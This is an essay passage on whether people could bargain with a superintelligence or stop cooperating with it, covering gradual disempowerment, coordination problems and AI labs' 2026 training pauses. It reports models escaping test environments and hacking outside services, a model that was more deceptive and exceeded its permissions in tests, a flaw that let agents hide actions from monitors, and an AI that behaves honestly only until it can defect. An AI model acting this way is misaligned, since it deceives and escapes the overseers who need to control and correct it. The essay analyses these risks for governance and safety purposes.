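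### How far the comparison with broken treaties carries

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI with the European powers that drove Native Americans off land guaranteed by treaty. Those powers had become too strong to fear retaliation and had little reputation to lose, so from their own point of view they were in the last round of the game.

The comparison fits the land treaties of the United States fairly well, though "last round" is a loose description. The government kept signing treaties with other nations for decades after breaking earlier ones, and their ability to see its record did little to restrain it.

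The treaties are weaker evidence that strong parties generally break their word. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers rewarded their foreign supporters generously. A commenter on Lermen's essay also points to the extensive trade in furs and deerskins between colonists and Native Americans. That trade did not stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land.

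Wanting a partner's output did not always restrain the stronger side either. The East India Company often began its operations in India by making deals with local factions. It offered to help Mir Jafar, a military commander, become ruler of Bengal, and soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. We cannot infer from any of these cases how much a superintelligence would need from people, which is the main point in dispute.

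### Things that force cannot take

A superintelligence could seize land, fuel and machinery. It could not seize work that people have yet to do, but it could force them to do it, as officials did in the Congo Free State. Even if it used no force, human labor would be worth little to it if machines could do the same work for less.

Private knowledge is also hard to seize while it exists only in someone's head. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will replace people according to how easily it can measure their work, not how skilled the work is. Tasks that are hard to measure will pay well, but the premium disappears once someone finds a way to measure them. An engineer who can hear that a turbine is about to fail can sell that knowledge until the owner installs better sensors, but she can't take it back once she has shared it.

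Human consent stays scarce however capable AI becomes, because nobody can take it by force and no machine can give it on a person's behalf. But scarcity alone does not make it valuable. An AI that wants people's consent for its own sake already cares about them to some extent, and that concern protects them more than any bargain does. An AI without such concern needs their consent only while they control something it wants to use.

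### While AI still needs people

People have much more to bargain with before AI can run power stations, make chips and repair machines without them. Even during that period, an AI may need only some people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ both humans and AIs. In one projected path, people who are good at coordinating others move from human teams to AI teams as AI improves and keep their jobs, while people who are better at doing the work themselves lose their jobs. Wages fall for both groups.

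Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a year to a perfectly patient AI, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that it will stop needing people. It can expect ten years of cooperation, worth 30, so it would not give that up for a gain of 5, but it would for a gain of 50 that was available only now. If the 50 will still be available after it stops needing people, it does better to cooperate until then and take the 50 later. We should therefore expect honest behaviour during the transition both from an AI that will keep its promises and from one that is waiting to take the gain.

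Some AI safety researchers hope to make deals during the transition with early AI systems whose aims conflict with human aims. An early AI might agree because it, too, could lose out if a later AI with different aims took over. A 2026 taxonomy groups the barriers to such deals into three kinds: the two sides may have too little to gain, the AI may not trust the humans, and the humans may not trust the AI. The gains and each side's trust roughly multiply, so a deal fails if any of them is zero, but a generous offer can make up for some distrust.

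In many of these deals the AI is the weaker party. A company could pay it and then take the money back, and the AI could not go to court. Developers can also deceive it about whether the deal is real. Payments that the AI can check and use immediately would reduce these risks.

Developers may have only a short time to make deals with an AI. While they can fully control it, they can get what they want without offering anything in return. If its abilities then increase suddenly, they may have nothing large enough to offer. Some of what an AI could offer is also easier to check than the rest. If it showed developers where it had sabotaged their research, they could check this at once, but they could not check a promise never to seize power, which is the promise they would most want it to keep.

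## Whether humanity could carry out a threat to stop cooperating

Suppose a superintelligence would lose something it values if people stopped working with it. It still has no reason to keep its agreements if it expects people to keep working with it whatever it does. They might continue because they could not manage without the AI for long. Even if they could, each firm or country might gain by continuing while the others stopped.

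### Losing the ability to manage without AI

A society that gets its medicine and food through an AI would suffer as soon as it stopped cooperating with it, much like the villager who needs the merchant's salt. How badly it would suffer depends on what people can still do for themselves.

Imagine a hospital where 500 staff treat 1,000 patients a day. It installs an AI system that lets 200 staff do the same work. It dismisses nobody, but it stops replacing people who leave. A year later it has 450 staff, who could treat 900 patients a day without the AI, so switching it off would mean turning away 100. Once only 200 staff remain, they could treat 400 without it, so switching it off would mean turning away 600. The hospital has then in effect given up the option of switching off the AI, although nobody there decided to.

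Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar drift across whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As AI replaces human work and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, including the influence they have through voting and buying. This could happen without any single breakthrough or a hostile AI. A slow loss is hard to answer with a stoppage because people who lose influence a little at a time may never agree on when to stop, whereas the villager knows which day the merchant failed to pay her.

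Whether people could stop cooperating depends partly on where their income comes from. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic necessities. Governments could prevent the hardship by paying people an income, but that would not restore their power to refuse. People living on payments from an AI-run economy could not strike, because they would have no work to withhold, and whoever controlled the payments could cut them off.

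Habits could change too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* credits Kulveit and colleagues with the good point that, until now, only cultures that kept people productive could last, because people had to work to stay alive. If AI does the work, ways of life that leave people unable to look after themselves could spread.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts like this one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a strong assumption, because people who are losing their jobs can vote, strike or block the building of data centres long before they are helpless. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that nobody has to intend the loss of influence, but it is less clear that people would fail to resist it in time.

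Surveys of how many firms use AI do not measure how dependent those firms have become on it. They count a firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same way as a hospital that could not dispense drugs without AI. A better measure would be how much work an organisation could still do a week after losing its AI systems.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Without that help, Anthropic would probably slow down but not stop, since its staff were managing with much less of it a year earlier.

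The security work that AI does may be harder to give up. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If so, OpenAI could not switch off all its AI at once without also losing the models that protect it.

### Stopping together

Suppose five firms supply a superintelligence with chips, and stopping for six months would cost each of them 10 in lost sales. If all five stop, the AI goes back to honouring an agreement that is worth 30 to each firm, so each gains 20 overall. If one firm keeps selling, the AI has enough chips to get by, so the stoppage fails and that firm gains 15 in extra business.

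Each firm does better to stop if it is sure that the other four will too. If it expects even one of them to keep selling, it would lose 10 by stopping and gain nothing.

The AI can also break the stoppage by paying one firm to keep selling. If the AI would lose 100 in a complete stoppage, it can offer the firm 10. The firm then gets 25 by selling and 20 by stopping, so it sells. Bruges tried something similar during the German embargo when it offered trading privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused, but a superintelligence could make its offer to every supplier and would need only one to accept.

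Developers already face a version of this problem with each other. An account of a proposed pause in AI development, published by Fudan University, explains that one laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone, because its competitors would overtake it and AI would be no safer. The proposal therefore requires leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time and under the same conditions, with some way to verify that they have stopped.

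Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American AI developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

In 2026, both companies stopped some of their work even though doing so hurt them. They could still stop their systems whenever they chose, so these cases are evidence about whether humans are willing to stop, not about how a superintelligence would respond.

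The first pause covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI paused after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also paused because early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

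| | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
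| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Work on other models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller-scale research |

These pauses were a burden on OpenAI. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) points out that the company was also under commercial pressure. Its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

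However, OpenAI resumed training as soon as it thought it had fixed the problem. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI repaired them and barred internet access before resuming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some of the agents had reached the live internet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large training run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

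*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates to 17 November. By then, staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had committed to either step for all its models.

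Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because no incident forced it. The company put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, to improve safety and security. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), the delay may be extended and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

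Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The two decisions can be reconciled because a six-week delay shrinks Anthropic's lead, whereas an open-ended pause could eliminate it. Amodei calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So far, both companies have accepted delays of weeks, but neither has shown that it would accept falling behind permanently.

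Outsiders also have to take the companies' reasons largely on trust. Liu reports that some readers suspect a company could blame safety for a training run that had just gone badly.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models and internal work, but customers kept the products they already relied on, so no hospital had to turn away patients. The pauses show that companies will sometimes risk losing ground to a rival, but not whether a public would accept shortages to carry out a threat.

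### Keeping the option open

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument and knows of no good solution. Some measures could still make it easier for humanity to stop cooperating, though all of them have drawbacks.

**Fallback capacity.** The hospital could keep 400 staff instead of 200, so that it could treat 800 patients a day without AI. This would double its wage bill, and a competitor that kept no reserve could undercut it. Hospitals would therefore need a legal requirement or public money to keep the extra staff. The staff would also need to practise working without AI. If they did so one day a month, the hospital would treat 200 fewer patients that day, less than 1 per cent of its monthly total. They might also discover that the fallback doesn't work, for instance because an AI runs the power supply or drug deliveries.

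Stockpiles have to last long enough that a superintelligence would lose more from people's refusal to cooperate than it would gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose it gains 50 by breaking the agreement and loses 3 for each week that people refuse to work with it. If people have food for 13 weeks, it can expect to lose 39, so it breaks the agreement and waits, even though the stockpile was expensive. If they have food for 17 weeks, it can expect to lose 51, so it keeps the agreement.

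People could attempt a limited stoppage, withholding only what they can spare. For example, they might refuse to build new data centres while the AI went on running hospitals. The 2026 pauses worked roughly like this, and they hurt developers and investors instead of patients. But a limited stoppage works only if the AI wants what people are withholding. The AI could also respond by shutting down the hospital systems, leaving people with the full stoppage they had hoped to avoid.

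It is easier to agree in advance to stop than to agree once stopping has become painful. OpenAI has a small-scale rule of this kind. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so nobody has to argue for stopping at the time. False alarms waste some work, and the rule fails if the monitoring misses a violation. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

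A different weakness is that a company can rewrite its own promise when keeping it begins to look burdensome, as Anthropic's change of policy in February illustrates. Amodei now wants legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. His proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

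Such laws would delay whatever good the more capable models could do. They could also fail if legislators set the thresholds too high, or if developers in other countries kept training them. An international agreement would need inspectors who could find hidden training, which is probably harder than confirming an announced pause. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, but this helps only in countries that let them in.

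Even a well-enforced agreement requires the capacity to manage without the AI. A government that has promised to switch off an AI will struggle to do so if its hospitals would then have to turn away 60% of their patients.
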